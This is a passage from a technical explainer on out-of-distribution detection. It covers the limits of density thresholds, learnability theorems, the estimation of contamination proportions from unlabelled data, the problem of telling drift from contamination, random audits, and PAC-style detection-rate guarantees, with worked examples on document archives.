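A uniform p_out is also less neutral than it sounds, because which distribution is uniform depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose the documents in an archive have a median length of 1,000 words, and the logarithms of their lengths follow a normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density is the same at 100 words as at 10,000. On the word-count scale, the density is a hundred times higher at 100 words, because the same interval on the logarithmic scale covers a hundred times as many word counts at 10,000. A density threshold on the logarithms would treat the two lengths alike, while a threshold on the word counts could flag the 10,000-word documents and not the 100-word ones.

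The implied OOD data also change with the assumed distribution of document lengths. If every length up to 100,000 words is equally likely, 90% of OOD documents have more than 10,000 words, compared with only 20% if every order of magnitude from 1 to 100,000 words is equally likely.

Le Lan and Dinh show that there is almost no limit to this effect. If z = f(x) is a reversible re-encoding of a single number x, the density of z is

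p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, by choosing how much to stretch at each point, one can give every input almost any density, as long as the densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. For example, replacing each value of the normal distribution with its percentile produces a uniform distribution. Every input then has the same density, so a density threshold can't rank them. No information is lost, because anyone could convert the percentiles back to the original values.

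In one example, most pixels are shades of near-black and a few are white. A person would call the white ones anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours, so each shade is no more common than white, and a perfect density model would score both as equally normal.

The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because re-encoding multiplies p_in and p_out by the same factor, which cancels. But using the ratio requires assuming a particular p_out.

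Strings of text have probabilities instead of densities, and a reversible re-encoding doesn't change those probabilities. But somebody still has to decide which strings count as the same, and Le Lan and Dinh list tokenization (how a system splits text into units) and the reduction of words to their dictionary forms among the arbitrary choices. For example, a thousand form letters that differ only in names and dates are each unique and improbable, but they become one very common document if the system removes those details before scoring.

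### Every score has a blind spot

An obvious fix is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This makes some sense for complicated data. If an input consists of 100 independent numbers from the normal distribution above, density is highest where all the numbers are zero, yet nearly every input lies at a distance of about 10 from that point. An input close to all zeros would therefore be very strange. Researchers call the region where nearly all inputs fall the typical set.

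Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that choosing the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set of long strings of flips contains strings with about 75% heads. It excludes the all-heads string, although that is the most probable string. Replacing any one typical string with the all-heads string would give a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. So the typical set's small size and its share of nearly all the probability are not reasons to prefer it. Someone who expects repetitive boilerplate has a good reason to flag the all-heads string, but that reason is an expectation about p_out.

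Zhang and colleagues then prove a more general result. A detector gives each input a single score, and many different inputs share the same score. A different distribution, p_out, can therefore have exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data if, among the inputs with each score, it makes some more common and others rarer. At every threshold the TPR then equals the FPR, which is no better than guessing. The construction works for any score that leaves some variety among inputs with the same value, even if the detector's builders know p_in perfectly.

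Their illustration uses two independent normal variables and scores each point by its density under p_in, which depends only on the point's distance from the centre. If every point moves to the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, at the same distance from the centre, the density score can't distinguish the moved points from the originals. A detector that checked whether the coordinates were equal would catch all the moved points without a false alarm, but it would miss other out-of-distribution data. For text, the equivalent might be a batch of documents that cover one new subject but have the same distribution of perplexities as the old collection.

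This result applies to detectors that judge one input at a time. Someone who looked at a hundred of the moved points together would notice the line immediately. Each detector has some p_out on which it fails, but the result doesn't show that every detector fails on the same one. Combining several scores doesn't avoid the problem, since the combination is itself a score.

### Do ID and OOD data overlap?

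Zhang and colleagues disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about why density models fail in practice, as the models did on the pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models. They think it's reasonable to assume that those pictures don't overlap with the training photographs, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero.

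The errors needn't be large. Suppose there are a million possible ID documents, all equally likely, and 100 possible OOD documents. A model that moves 0.01% of its probability from the ID documents to the OOD ones would look almost perfect by the usual measures of fit, but it would make each OOD document slightly more probable than each ID document.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight random noise to the images makes the distributions overlap everywhere. Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can test the assumption of no overlap. For documents, whether the distributions overlap probably depends on what detail the system keeps, since an invoice and a purchase order differ on paper but may be identical in a blurred thumbnail.

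If the distributions overlap, improving the density model can make detection worse. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator as the source of ID data, so that they knew p_in exactly, and photographs of celebrities as OOD data. Detection with the true density had an AUROC of 0.96, while detection with the density from a partly trained copy of the generator reached 0.98.

### Learning without knowing the proportion

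In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out when an algorithm can find a good detector, given enough ID data. They start with a set of possible worlds, each made up of a p_in, a p_out and a proportion π. The algorithm receives n examples from p_in and must choose a detector from a fixed class, such as all neural networks of a certain size. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error in the class as n grows, at a rate that holds in every world in the set.

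They call the error the risk. When there is only one class of ID data and all mistakes count equally, it is

R = (1 − π) FPR + π (1 − TPR)

With several ID classes, the first term also counts ID documents that the system accepts but puts in the wrong class.

The training examples include no OOD data, so they carry no information about π. Fang and colleagues therefore focus on what they call prior-unknown spaces. If such a space contains a world, it also contains every world with the same p_in and p_out and any π in [0, 1). The training data come from the same p_in in all of these worlds, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing different detectors for them. Their Theorem 1 shows that learning in a prior-unknown space means finding one detector that is close to the best for every weighting of false alarms against misses.

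This is difficult with the normal ID data and uniform OOD data from the first table, because the best threshold depends on π. The detector with the lowest risk flags points more than 2.04 from zero when π is 50%, and more than 3.65 from zero when π is 1%. An algorithm that chooses 2.04 when π is 1% will misclassify 4.3% of inputs, compared with 0.4% for the best threshold and 1% for flagging nothing.

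AUROC avoids this difficulty because both thresholds use the same ranking of points. Theorem 1 shows that letting π vary does not affect whether an algorithm can learn to maximize AUROC.

### When learning is impossible

Fang and colleagues give a test for whether ignorance of π is fatal, the linear condition. Find the lowest error on ID data that any detector in the class can achieve, then the lowest error on OOD data, allowing a different detector for each. The condition holds if a single detector can come as close as we like to combining the two. In symbols, for every weight α from 0 up to 1,

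min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

where R_in is the error on ID data, R_out is the error on OOD data, R_α is their weighted average, and each minimum is over all detectors in the class (strictly, the limit that they can approach).

If there is one ID class and the class of detectors includes one that flags nothing and one that flags everything, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, because the first detector has no false alarms and the second has no misses. For the normal and uniform distributions with α at 50%, the left-hand side is about 12%, so the condition fails. No algorithm can therefore learn to minimize the risk without knowing π, even though p_in and p_out are fixed and simple.

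The same thing happens whenever ID and OOD data overlap and the class contains near-perfect detectors for each kind of data separately. More generally, OOD detection is not learnable under risk if the set contains every possible world and the class has at least two detectors that disagree about what to flag (Theorem 4).

Ruling out overlap is not enough to fix this. Theorem 5 considers all worlds in which no input can be both ID and OOD:

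supp(p_in) ∩ supp(p_out) = ∅

Here supp, the support, is roughly the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. Learning still fails if every input has some detector in the class that flags it, there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the class can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. In standard classification a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, but here such a class can't draw all the boundaries that different combinations of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data require.

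Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC, where the difficulty comes from p_out alone. Suppose the OOD data could be all copies of document A or all copies of document B, and both documents also appear occasionally in the ID data. The best ranking puts A at the top in the first case and B at the top in the second, but ID data can't show which case applies.

In principle, Theorem 5 doesn't apply to text with a maximum length, because the number of possible documents is finite. Fang and colleagues show that large enough neural networks can learn to separate non-overlapping distributions when the number of possible inputs is finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 different documents of 1,000 words. If we assume only that ID and OOD data don't overlap, a detector can be sure a document is ID only if it exactly matches one in the training data.

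### When learning succeeds

Theorem 11 gives a more useful positive result. It covers the case where there is a finite list of possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded. OOD detection is then learnable under risk exactly when the class of detectors meets a compatibility condition: for each p_in on the list, a single detector must be nearly the best on ID data and nearly the best on every kind of OOD data that might accompany it. Formally, for any tolerance ε above zero there must be a detector h such that

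R_in(h) ≤ min R_in + ε and R_out(h) ≤ min R_out + ε

for every possible p_out. The gap between the algorithm's risk and the lowest possible risk then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

The developer has to know in advance that one boundary will separate in-distribution data from everything else that might arrive. One boundary could be enough for an archive of invoices that sometimes receives sheet music, but it is unlikely to be enough if people also send in forged invoices.

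Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, look for other assumptions that would be enough to make detection learnable, and relax the definition of learning. Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform, meaning that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is the same in every world, so a developer could know it in advance. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still finish with an accurate detector, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the world. A developer could keep collecting documents until the algorithm stopped, but couldn't know in advance how many it would need.

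Their basic method considers every world that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if it would not be OOD in any of them. Which inputs it accepts depends on the assumptions. If there is a gap of at least τ between ID and OOD data, the detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training example. If the ID region is convex, meaning that any point between two ID points is also ID, it can accept everything between the training examples.

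| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a bounded ID region |
| No overlap, and p_in or p_out is smooth | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a bounded ID region |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
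| As above, and p_in has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

"Smooth" here means the density can't change by more than a known amount over a given distance. This row justifies the density threshold. If p_in is smooth and ID and OOD data never overlap, p_in must fall gradually to zero before the OOD region begins, so it is safe to accept inputs where p_in is clearly above zero. The narrow peaks in the first table break the assumption because they lie in the middle of the ID data.

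Fang and colleagues conjectured that OOD detection is learnable if the class of detectors contains a perfect one for each world and is simple enough for ordinary classification. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this using a class in which each detector flags one point on a line segment and accepts all the others. No finite sample of ID data can show which point to flag. They also prove that, if we assume only that ID and OOD data don't overlap, every algorithm has an expected error of at least π(1 − π) in some worlds, where π is the proportion of OOD data. When π is 1%, this is 0.99%, hardly better than the 1% error of flagging nothing.

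They also work out when knowing π helps. If a perfect detector exists in every world, knowing π makes no difference to whether learning is possible. An algorithm that brings the total error close to zero must bring both kinds of error close to zero, so its detector is good for any π. If ID and OOD data overlap, the best detectors for different values of π may be completely different, and an algorithm that isn't given π has no basis for choosing among them. Some sets of worlds with such overlap are learnable only if π is known.

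Both papers assume that the ID data in deployment come from the same distribution as the training data, but the web and arXiv figures show that this is often false. Drift makes the problem harder, particularly because unlabelled data alone aren't always enough to tell it from contamination.

### Useful detectors that are not universal

A detector can be useful without meeting the high standard these theorems set. The normal and uniform distributions are not learnable under risk when π is unknown, but a density threshold with a fixed FPR of 5%, which doesn't depend on π, still detects 80% of the OOD data. Larson and Leach measured AUROCs of up to 0.96 for document classifiers, which doesn't conflict with the theorems because the measurements come from one collection of OOD pages.

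The theorems also concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the theorems in effect let an adversary choose the world, whereas no adversary chooses the benchmarks on which detectors do well. They suggest average-case analysis might give more positive results. That seems right for an archive that receives misfiled documents, but less so for one that receives spam or forgeries, whose authors can change them until they get past the detector.

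A developer can also prepare for several kinds of OOD data at once, though the detector will catch less of each kind than if it targeted that kind alone. In the example from the first table, suppose half of the detector's 5% FPR comes from flagging points far from zero and half from flagging points close to zero. It would catch 78% of the uniform data instead of 80%, and 25% of the narrow peak at zero instead of none. This is worthwhile if both kinds are likely to occur. The detector would still miss all of the peak at 1.

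Experiments on images show how much the choice of p_out can matter. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish ID images from a comparison set, which plays the role of p_out in the likelihood ratio. They used two comparison sets, one made of cropped and enlarged pieces of the ID images and the other a large general collection of photographs. Both also included the full ID images.

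When the ID data were small photographs of animals and vehicles and the OOD data were pictures of scenes, the AUROC was 0.37 with the cropped images as the comparison set and 0.97 with the general collection. The general collection did better in most of the tests. But when the ID data were photographs from a hundred categories, the cropped images gave a higher AUROC for scenes (0.95 against 0.84) and house numbers (0.98 against 0.88), while the general collection was far better for faces (0.91 against 0.39). A developer with only the ID photographs could not have known which comparison set to use.

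## Can the proportion be estimated from unlabelled deployment data?

Once a detector is in use, its operators can collect a large sample of the documents it receives. Nobody has labelled these documents, but they come from the mixture p_deploy, and the operators still have clean ID documents to compare them with. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that this comparison helps a great deal with ranking. Dividing the mixture formula by p_in(x) gives

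p_deploy(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The left-hand side rises whenever the likelihood ratio on the right rises, so both put documents in the same order. A developer can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell clean ID documents from unlabelled ones, and with enough data its ranking will approach the best possible one. The narrow peak at zero, which a density threshold missed, would show up as an excess of deployment data near zero. The developer doesn't need to know π, but π must be above zero. The guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/π as OOD data get rarer.

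The cutoff still depends on π. Finding π from a sample of a mixture and a sample of one of its components is called mixture proportion estimation, and it has no unique answer without a further condition.

### Many proportions fit the same data

Suppose an archive's ID documents are 80% typed and 20% handwritten, while the documents now arriving are 60% typed and 40% handwritten. If the system records nothing else about them, p_in = (0.8, 0.2) and p_deploy = (0.6, 0.4). Rearranging the mixture formula gives the OOD distribution that each π implies:

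p_out = (p_deploy − (1 − π) p_in) / π

The table also shows how well a detector would do if it flagged every handwritten document.

| Proportion π | OOD data (typed, handwritten) | TPR | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (0, 1) | 100% | 62.5% |
| 50% | (0.4, 0.6) | 60% | 75% |
| 100% | (0.6, 0.4) | 40% | 100% |

Every π from 25% to 100% gives a valid p_out. Below 25%, p_out would have to give typed documents a negative probability. Every value in this range fits the data exactly, so collecting more unlabelled documents wouldn't narrow the range. The best policy also depends on π. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, it is best to flag only handwritten documents when π is below 62.5%, and to flag everything when π is above that.

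The ambiguity arises because some OOD data may look exactly like ID data. When π is 50%, the OOD distribution (0.4, 0.6) is an equal mixture of (0, 1) and p_in. Counting more of the documents that look like ID data as OOD raises π without changing the overall distribution. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even π = 100% is possible, which would mean that another source has completely replaced the original.

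The data determine the smallest possible π. ID documents of any kind can't outnumber all the documents of that kind, so (1 − π) p_in(x) can't exceed p_deploy(x) for any x. The largest possible ID share is therefore the lowest value of p_deploy(x) / p_in(x). *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) restates this result from Blanchard and colleagues. In the archive, the ratio is 0.75 for typed documents and 2 for handwritten ones, so the ID share is at most 75% and π is at least 25%.

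Any detector can supply a lower bound of this kind. If it flags a share f of the deployment documents, then

π ≥ (f − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

because its TPR can't be above 1. Holzwarth and colleagues used the same formula to find the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts, with the presence of a word in place of a detector's alarm. Blanchard and colleagues search a whole class of detectors for the one that gives the highest bound, after subtracting a margin for sampling error. If the result is above zero, the developer can be confident that some OOD data are present. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) gives a similar lower bound on the number of outliers in a particular batch, such as a test set of 100 items.

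Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful upper bound on π that is valid for every pair of distributions, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. This is because the OOD data might differ from the ID data only in lacking some extremely rare kind of document, and a sample of any given size might contain no examples of it. For the same reason, every estimator of π has some distributions on which its average error stays above a fixed amount, however large the sample. The exception for finite inputs again doesn't help in practice with text.

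### When is the minimum the right answer?

The usual way to get a single answer is to assume irreducibility, which means that p_out doesn't contain a hidden portion of p_in. Formally, there is no distribution Q and no γ above zero for which

p_out = (1 − γ) Q + γ p_in

Blanchard and colleagues called a p_out of this kind a "proper novelty distribution", while later papers such as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) call the condition irreducibility. Under this condition, the true π is the smallest value that fits. In the archive, this value is 25%, the only one at which the OOD data include no typed documents. At 50%, half of the OOD data follow p_in, so γ is 0.5 and the condition fails.

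Irreducibility allows a good deal of overlap, because it requires only that p_out(x) / p_in(x) gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere among the ID data. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, which satisfy the condition as long as the ID data are at least as spread out as the OOD data. The narrow peaks at 0 and 1 from the earlier examples also satisfy it, even though they lie in the middle of the ID data.

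The uniform distribution from −10 to 10 meets the condition, but this doesn't help in practice. The ratio reaches zero only beyond ±10, where fewer than one ID point in 10²² falls. In any real sample, the lowest ratio would be about 0.125, at the centre. A π of 10% would then be estimated as about 8.7%, and no feasible amount of data would correct the error.

For a text corpus, the practical test is whether some fairly common kind of ID document almost never comes from the OOD source. An invoice archive that receives stray sheet music passes easily. An archive that receives forged invoices might also pass, even if nobody could identify any individual forgery. Suppose 30% of genuine invoices are for less than $100 and forgers never produce ones that small. If the share of small invoices in the archive falls to 27%, the ratio of the two shares is 0.9, so π is 10%.

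A corpus fails the test if the OOD source also sends ordinary documents of every kind. A newly connected department might send the archive normal invoices along with its sheet music. An estimator would then count only the unusual part of what the department sends, which is probably the only part that matters for the archive. The omission is a bigger problem for AI-assisted writing. A paper in which a language model corrected two commas looks like an unassisted paper, and papers of every kind may have been edited this way. The minimum then measures only visible assistance, and the total could be much higher.

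Unlabelled data can't show whether irreducibility holds, because other values of π fit the data equally well. Any argument for it has to rest on knowledge of where the documents come from.

### Estimating the minimum in practice

Practical estimators look for a region that OOD data rarely enter, then compare how much of each sample falls there. Storey's estimator, which the statistician John Storey proposed in 2002 for large batches of hypothesis tests, does this with p-values. A document's p-value is the probability that a random ID document would score at least as high, so a low p-value means that the document is unusual. With n clean ID documents for comparison, the usual estimate is

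p = (1 + number of clean documents scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

A conformal p-value computed from n reference points can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes this as a possible limitation, since a small reference set can't provide very strong evidence that a point is an outlier.

The p-values of ID documents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them should be above 0.5. If OOD documents all have low p-values, any shortfall above 0.5 must be due to them. For a general cut λ, the estimate is

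π̂ = 1 − (share of deployment p-values above λ) / (1 − λ)

Suppose 4,600 of 10,000 deployment documents have p-values above 0.5. About half of ID documents should fall in that range, which implies about 9,200 ID documents and a π̂ of 8%. But if a quarter of the OOD documents also have p-values above 0.5, the same count corresponds to a true π of 16%. Raising the threshold λ usually reduces this error, but it leaves fewer documents to count, which makes the estimate noisier.

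Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, find the region instead by training a neural network to distinguish known ID documents from unlabelled ones. ("PU" stands for positive and unlabelled, and the positives here are ID data.) They then use the network to score held-out documents of both kinds, and call the group that scores as most typical of ID data the top bin. If the bin holds 20% of the known ID documents and 18% of the unlabelled ones, the ID share is 18/20, or 90%, and π is 10%. If 2% of OOD documents also get into the bin, it holds 18.2% of the unlabelled documents and the estimate of π falls to 9%. A smaller bin is usually purer but contains fewer documents, so the method uses the bin size that gives the lowest upper confidence bound on the ID share.

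A large network can memorize the unlabelled ID documents and learn to classify them as not ID, which ruins the comparison. Garg and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the ID share and retraining the network without that share of the unlabelled documents, leaving out the ones that look most like ID data.

They tested this on film reviews, treating one sentiment as known and mixing in an equal number of reviews with the other. The estimated share of reviews with the other sentiment was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On a set of small images, the average error ranged from 2.6 points with a good network to 22.5 points with a simple one. The error for reviews is small relative to the true share of 50%, but it would be nearly as large as the true share if that were 1%.

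*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses Storey's formula in OOD detection, but for a different purpose. It applies the formula to seven p-values for a single image, one from each of seven neural networks that serve as detectors. This estimates the share of detectors for which the image looks ID, with λ chosen automatically from a bend in the sorted p-values. If that share is small, DSDE relaxes the threshold that the lowest p-values must meet. It then selects the detectors whose p-values meet the threshold, and flags the image as OOD if it selects any.

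With small photographs of animals and vehicles as ID data, DSDE missed 3.3% of OOD images at an FPR of about 5%, while the best single detector missed 11.1%. (Geng and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so they report these misses as false positives.) Most of the gain came from combining the detectors, since the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of combining p-values that doesn't estimate a proportion, missed only 3.8%. On a harder set of a hundred image categories, DSDE reduced the misses from 48.8% to 41.3%. DSDE doesn't give an operator the share of OOD images in the traffic, because the proportion it estimates describes the detectors' outputs for a single image.

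### When the mix of ID data changes

All the estimates of π so far assume that p_in has stayed the same. In the archive, a simpler explanation for the extra handwriting is that π is zero and the usual senders have started to submit more handwritten documents. If that is possible, the lower bound of 25% no longer holds, and every π from 0 to 100% fits the data.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) allows a limited change of this kind. The known classes may become more or less common, and one new class may appear, but documents within each known class must look the same as before. The motivating example is medical diagnosis when a new disease appears and the known ones change in frequency. The same assumption could apply to an archive if the ratio of invoices to letters changes but the invoices and letters themselves don't.

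Finding π requires a region where the new class never occurs and the known classes differ enough for their shares to be worked out. This isn't sufficient, because two such regions can give different answers. π can be found if each known class has a region where no other class occurs, or if the new class doesn't overlap with the known ones at all and the known classes differ enough from one another.

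When there are many known classes, estimating each one's share separately and calling the remainder new grossly underestimates the new class, because each estimate tends to be biased and the errors add up. The PULSE method instead estimates the relative frequencies of the known classes, resamples the training data to match, and then treats all the known classes as one, so that it has a single proportion left to estimate. In tests on seven datasets with artificial shifts, including one of posts from twenty newsgroups, PULSE classified the shifted data 10–25% more accurately than general methods for handling new classes.

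Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, object that common distributions, such as the normal, violate PULSE's conditions. They assume instead that each class's density, including the new one's, has the form

p_k(x) = p_0(x) exp(a_k + b_k · φ(x))

where p_0 is the density of one known class, φ(x) is a list of features that the developer chooses, and the data determine a_k and b_k. This allows the classes to overlap everywhere and still gives a unique π. It also gives a confidence interval for π, which PULSE doesn't.

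In simulations where the new class made up 40% of the data, PULSE overestimated that share by 5–6% in relative terms, or about two percentage points. Liu and colleagues' method had an average error below 1%, and its 95% intervals contained the true shares 93–95% of the time, but they had generated the data from distributions that fit their formula. On real data about mobile phones, where expensive phones were the new class and made up 40% of the data, their method estimated that share at 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE's estimate of 38.8% was slightly closer, but it put one known class at 36.8% when the true share was 20%. Neither test used text, and a new class that makes up 40% of the data is far easier to measure than one that makes up 1%.

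### Drift that looks like contamination

In a real archive, the documents within a known class drift too. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, works out what this does to Storey's estimator. Let ε be the amount by which drift reduces the share of ID p-values above λ, and let κ be the share of OOD p-values above λ. The average estimate is then

π + ((1 − π) ε − π κ) / (1 − λ)

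Suppose there are no OOD data, but drift has reduced the share of ID documents with p-values above 0.5 from 50% to 45%. The estimate of π will then be 10%. OOD documents with high p-values lower the estimate, so the two errors may partly cancel, but the operator can't tell how large either one is.

A mistake like this could easily happen with web text. The false positive rate of Visokay and colleagues' detector would rise from about 7% to 16.5% if bilingual pages went from a tenth of a collection to half. An operator who still assumed 7% would calculate that AI wrote at least about 10% of the pages, even if people had written all of them.

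A better estimator wouldn't remove the difficulty, because drift and contamination can produce exactly the same unlabelled data. Balachandran proves this by comparing two scenarios. Let P be the original distribution of ID scores, τ the score that a share α of ID documents exceed, and Q the distribution of ID scores above τ.

- In world A there are no OOD data. The ID data have drifted so that high scores are more common, and their new distribution is (1 − π) P + π Q.
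- In world B the ID data still follow P, but a share π of the traffic is OOD, and its scores follow Q. The distribution of all the traffic is (1 − π) P + π Q.

The traffic is the same in both worlds, so any procedure that doesn't use labels will choose its threshold in the same way in both. Suppose the operator wants an FPR of at most α even if the ID data drift. Consider a threshold t at or above τ, and let u be the share of Q that exceeds it. A share αu of P then exceeds t, so the share of all traffic above the threshold is

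(1 − π) αu + πu = u (π + α(1 − π))

In world A this is the FPR, since every document is ID, and it must be no more than α. In world B the TPR is u. Therefore

TPR ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

A threshold below τ isn't allowed, because it would make the FPR in world A larger than α.

An example with 10,000 documents and α = 10% illustrates the limit. In world A all the documents are ID, so the operator may flag at most 1,000. The table shows how many documents score above τ in world B.

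| Proportion π | ID documents above τ | OOD documents above τ | Highest TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 100 | 1,000 / 1,090 = 92% |
| 5% | 950 | 500 | 1,000 / 1,450 = 69% |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,900 = 53% |

Above τ, the ID and OOD documents in world B have the same distribution of scores, so a threshold in that range catches the same share of each. When π is 10%, flagging 1,000 of the 1,900 documents catches about 53% of the OOD ones. An operator who knew this was world B could set the threshold at τ and catch all the OOD documents at the permitted FPR of 10%. With an FPR limit of 5%, the highest TPRs would be 84%, 51% and 34%.

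These figures are for a worst case, in which the scores of the OOD data exactly match the upper tail of the ID data and the operator insists on protection against ID drift that would look the same. Much OOD data is easier to separate. If a batch of sheet music scores far above every invoice the archive has received, the operator can reasonably doubt that invoices have drifted that far, and a method that relies on this judgment can catch more. Balachandran says that the outliers in the paper's own benchmarks are far from the worst case. The theorem limits what a method can guarantee when it must allow for any drift of this kind, and the calibration procedure in the same paper allows a lower TPR to keep the FPR under control.

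Collecting more unlabelled documents wouldn't help, since the two worlds match exactly. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers that output a set of possible labels. More unlabelled inputs show more precisely which inputs are arriving, but they can't show which rule connects those inputs to their labels.

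### What labels add

Labelling a few documents can distinguish the two worlds. When π is 10%, world B has 1,000 OOD documents among the 1,900 that score above τ, while world A has none. If a reviewer in world B reads ten of those 1,900 at random, the chance of finding no OOD document is less than one in a thousand. When π is 1%, the reviewer needs to read 32 for a 95% chance of finding one.

A random audit of all the traffic can also give the upper bound that unlabelled data can't. If a proportion π of the documents is OOD, the chance that n random ones are all ID is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when π is more than about 3/n. So if an audit of 300 documents finds no OOD data, π is below about 1% with 95% confidence, whatever p_out is and however the ID data have drifted. To show that π is below 0.1%, the audit needs about 3,000 documents. If the audit of 300 finds three OOD documents, the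 95% interval for π runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. This interval is wide, but it is still useful for choosing a threshold because it rules out a π of 20%.

The audit must include documents that the detector didn't flag. Reviewers often read only the flagged documents, which measures precision but not how many OOD documents the detector missed.

The reviewer must also be able to recognize OOD data. Sheet music is easy to tell from an invoice, but detecting a good forgery may require a call to the supposed sender, and a reader often can't know whether a language model helped to write a page. Mistakes matter most when π is low. If π is 0.1%, an audit of 3,000 documents will include about 3 that are OOD. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of ID documents as OOD will add about 30 false finds.

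An audit is valid only for the period it samples. In the archive with two days of bursts, an operator who audits 300 documents from an earlier month will find no OOD documents and correctly conclude that π was below 1% at the time. Checking three documents every day would have worked better. Half of the documents on the burst days are OOD, so the six checked on those two days would include at least one OOD document 98% of the time. Gradual change also makes an audit out of date. AI-written text has recently spread on the web at about 0.7 percentage points a month. At that rate, a collection with none would pass 1% in about six weeks.

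## What is gained by assuming a model of the shift?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes two ways to prepare a system for data unlike its training data, one of which is to start from a well-specified model, meaning a family of distributions or rules that includes the true one. Developers often also assume covariate shift, which lets them weight each training example by how much more common it is in deployment than in training, then use the weighted examples to estimate how well the system will do on new data.

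The alternative is a partially specified model, which makes assumptions about only some aspects of the data. For example, suppose a quantity follows a straight line plus noise, and the noise averages zero whatever the input. These assumptions are enough to recover the line without specifying the shape of the noise, and the line stays the best predictor when the inputs change.

Well-specified models of the shift are hard to build, and errors in them are hard to notice. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption untestable and warn that it could lead to silent failures. Partially specified models require fewer assumptions, but may work only in simple situations or give very cautious predictions. They compare such assumptions to a contract. Most machine-learning systems are guaranteed to work only if training and deployment data have the same distribution, which is rare and hard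 to check, so a guarantee that holds under weaker conditions would be more useful.

Most methods that learn about OOD data from unlabelled deployment data make this weaker kind of assumption. They assume that the traffic is a mixture of p_in and some p_out, without specifying the shape of p_out.

### A guaranteed detection rate

A threshold set on in-distribution data controls the false positive rate (the share of in-distribution data wrongly flagged) but not the true positive rate (the share of out-of-distribution data caught). The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that thresholds for rejecting unfamiliar texts are hard to set because the share of such texts generally can't be estimated without prior knowledge. With that knowledge, an operator can guarantee a true positive rate.

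The method in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) needs a clean sample of ID data, an unlabelled sample from deployment, and π, the proportion of OOD data in deployment. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with a stated probability and to within a stated error. The paper gives the example of a survey of freshwater insects, in which a classifier trained on known species will also receive specimens of other species. Biologists may have a reasonable idea of how many such specimens to expect.

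Suppose the detector flags a share f of the deployment sample. By the mixture formula, f = π TPR + (1 − π) FPR, so

TPR = (f − (1 − π) FPR) / π

The operator can measure f, the share of the deployment sample that the detector flags, and the FPR on the clean sample. If f is 14% and the FPR is 5%, the same alarms imply a TPR of (14 − 4.5)/10, or 95%, when the proportion of out-of-distribution data, π, is 10%, but (14 − 4)/20, or 50%, when π is 20%.

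The algorithm repeats this calculation at every possible threshold and picks the highest one at which the calculated TPR meets the operator's target, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. In principle this works with any score, although a poor score will meet the target only by flagging a lot of ID data.

The guarantee holds only if p_in stays the same and future OOD data follow the same p_out as the sample, though p_out can have any shape. π can change afterwards, because a threshold that catches 95% of a certain mix of unknown insects does so whether they are common or rare. The operator therefore needs to know π only for the sample. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, because an adversary's data don't come from a fixed distribution.

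### An upper bound is safe but expensive

Operators will rarely know π exactly, but an upper bound is enough for the guarantee. The formula for the TPR can also be written as

TPR = FPR + (f − FPR) / π

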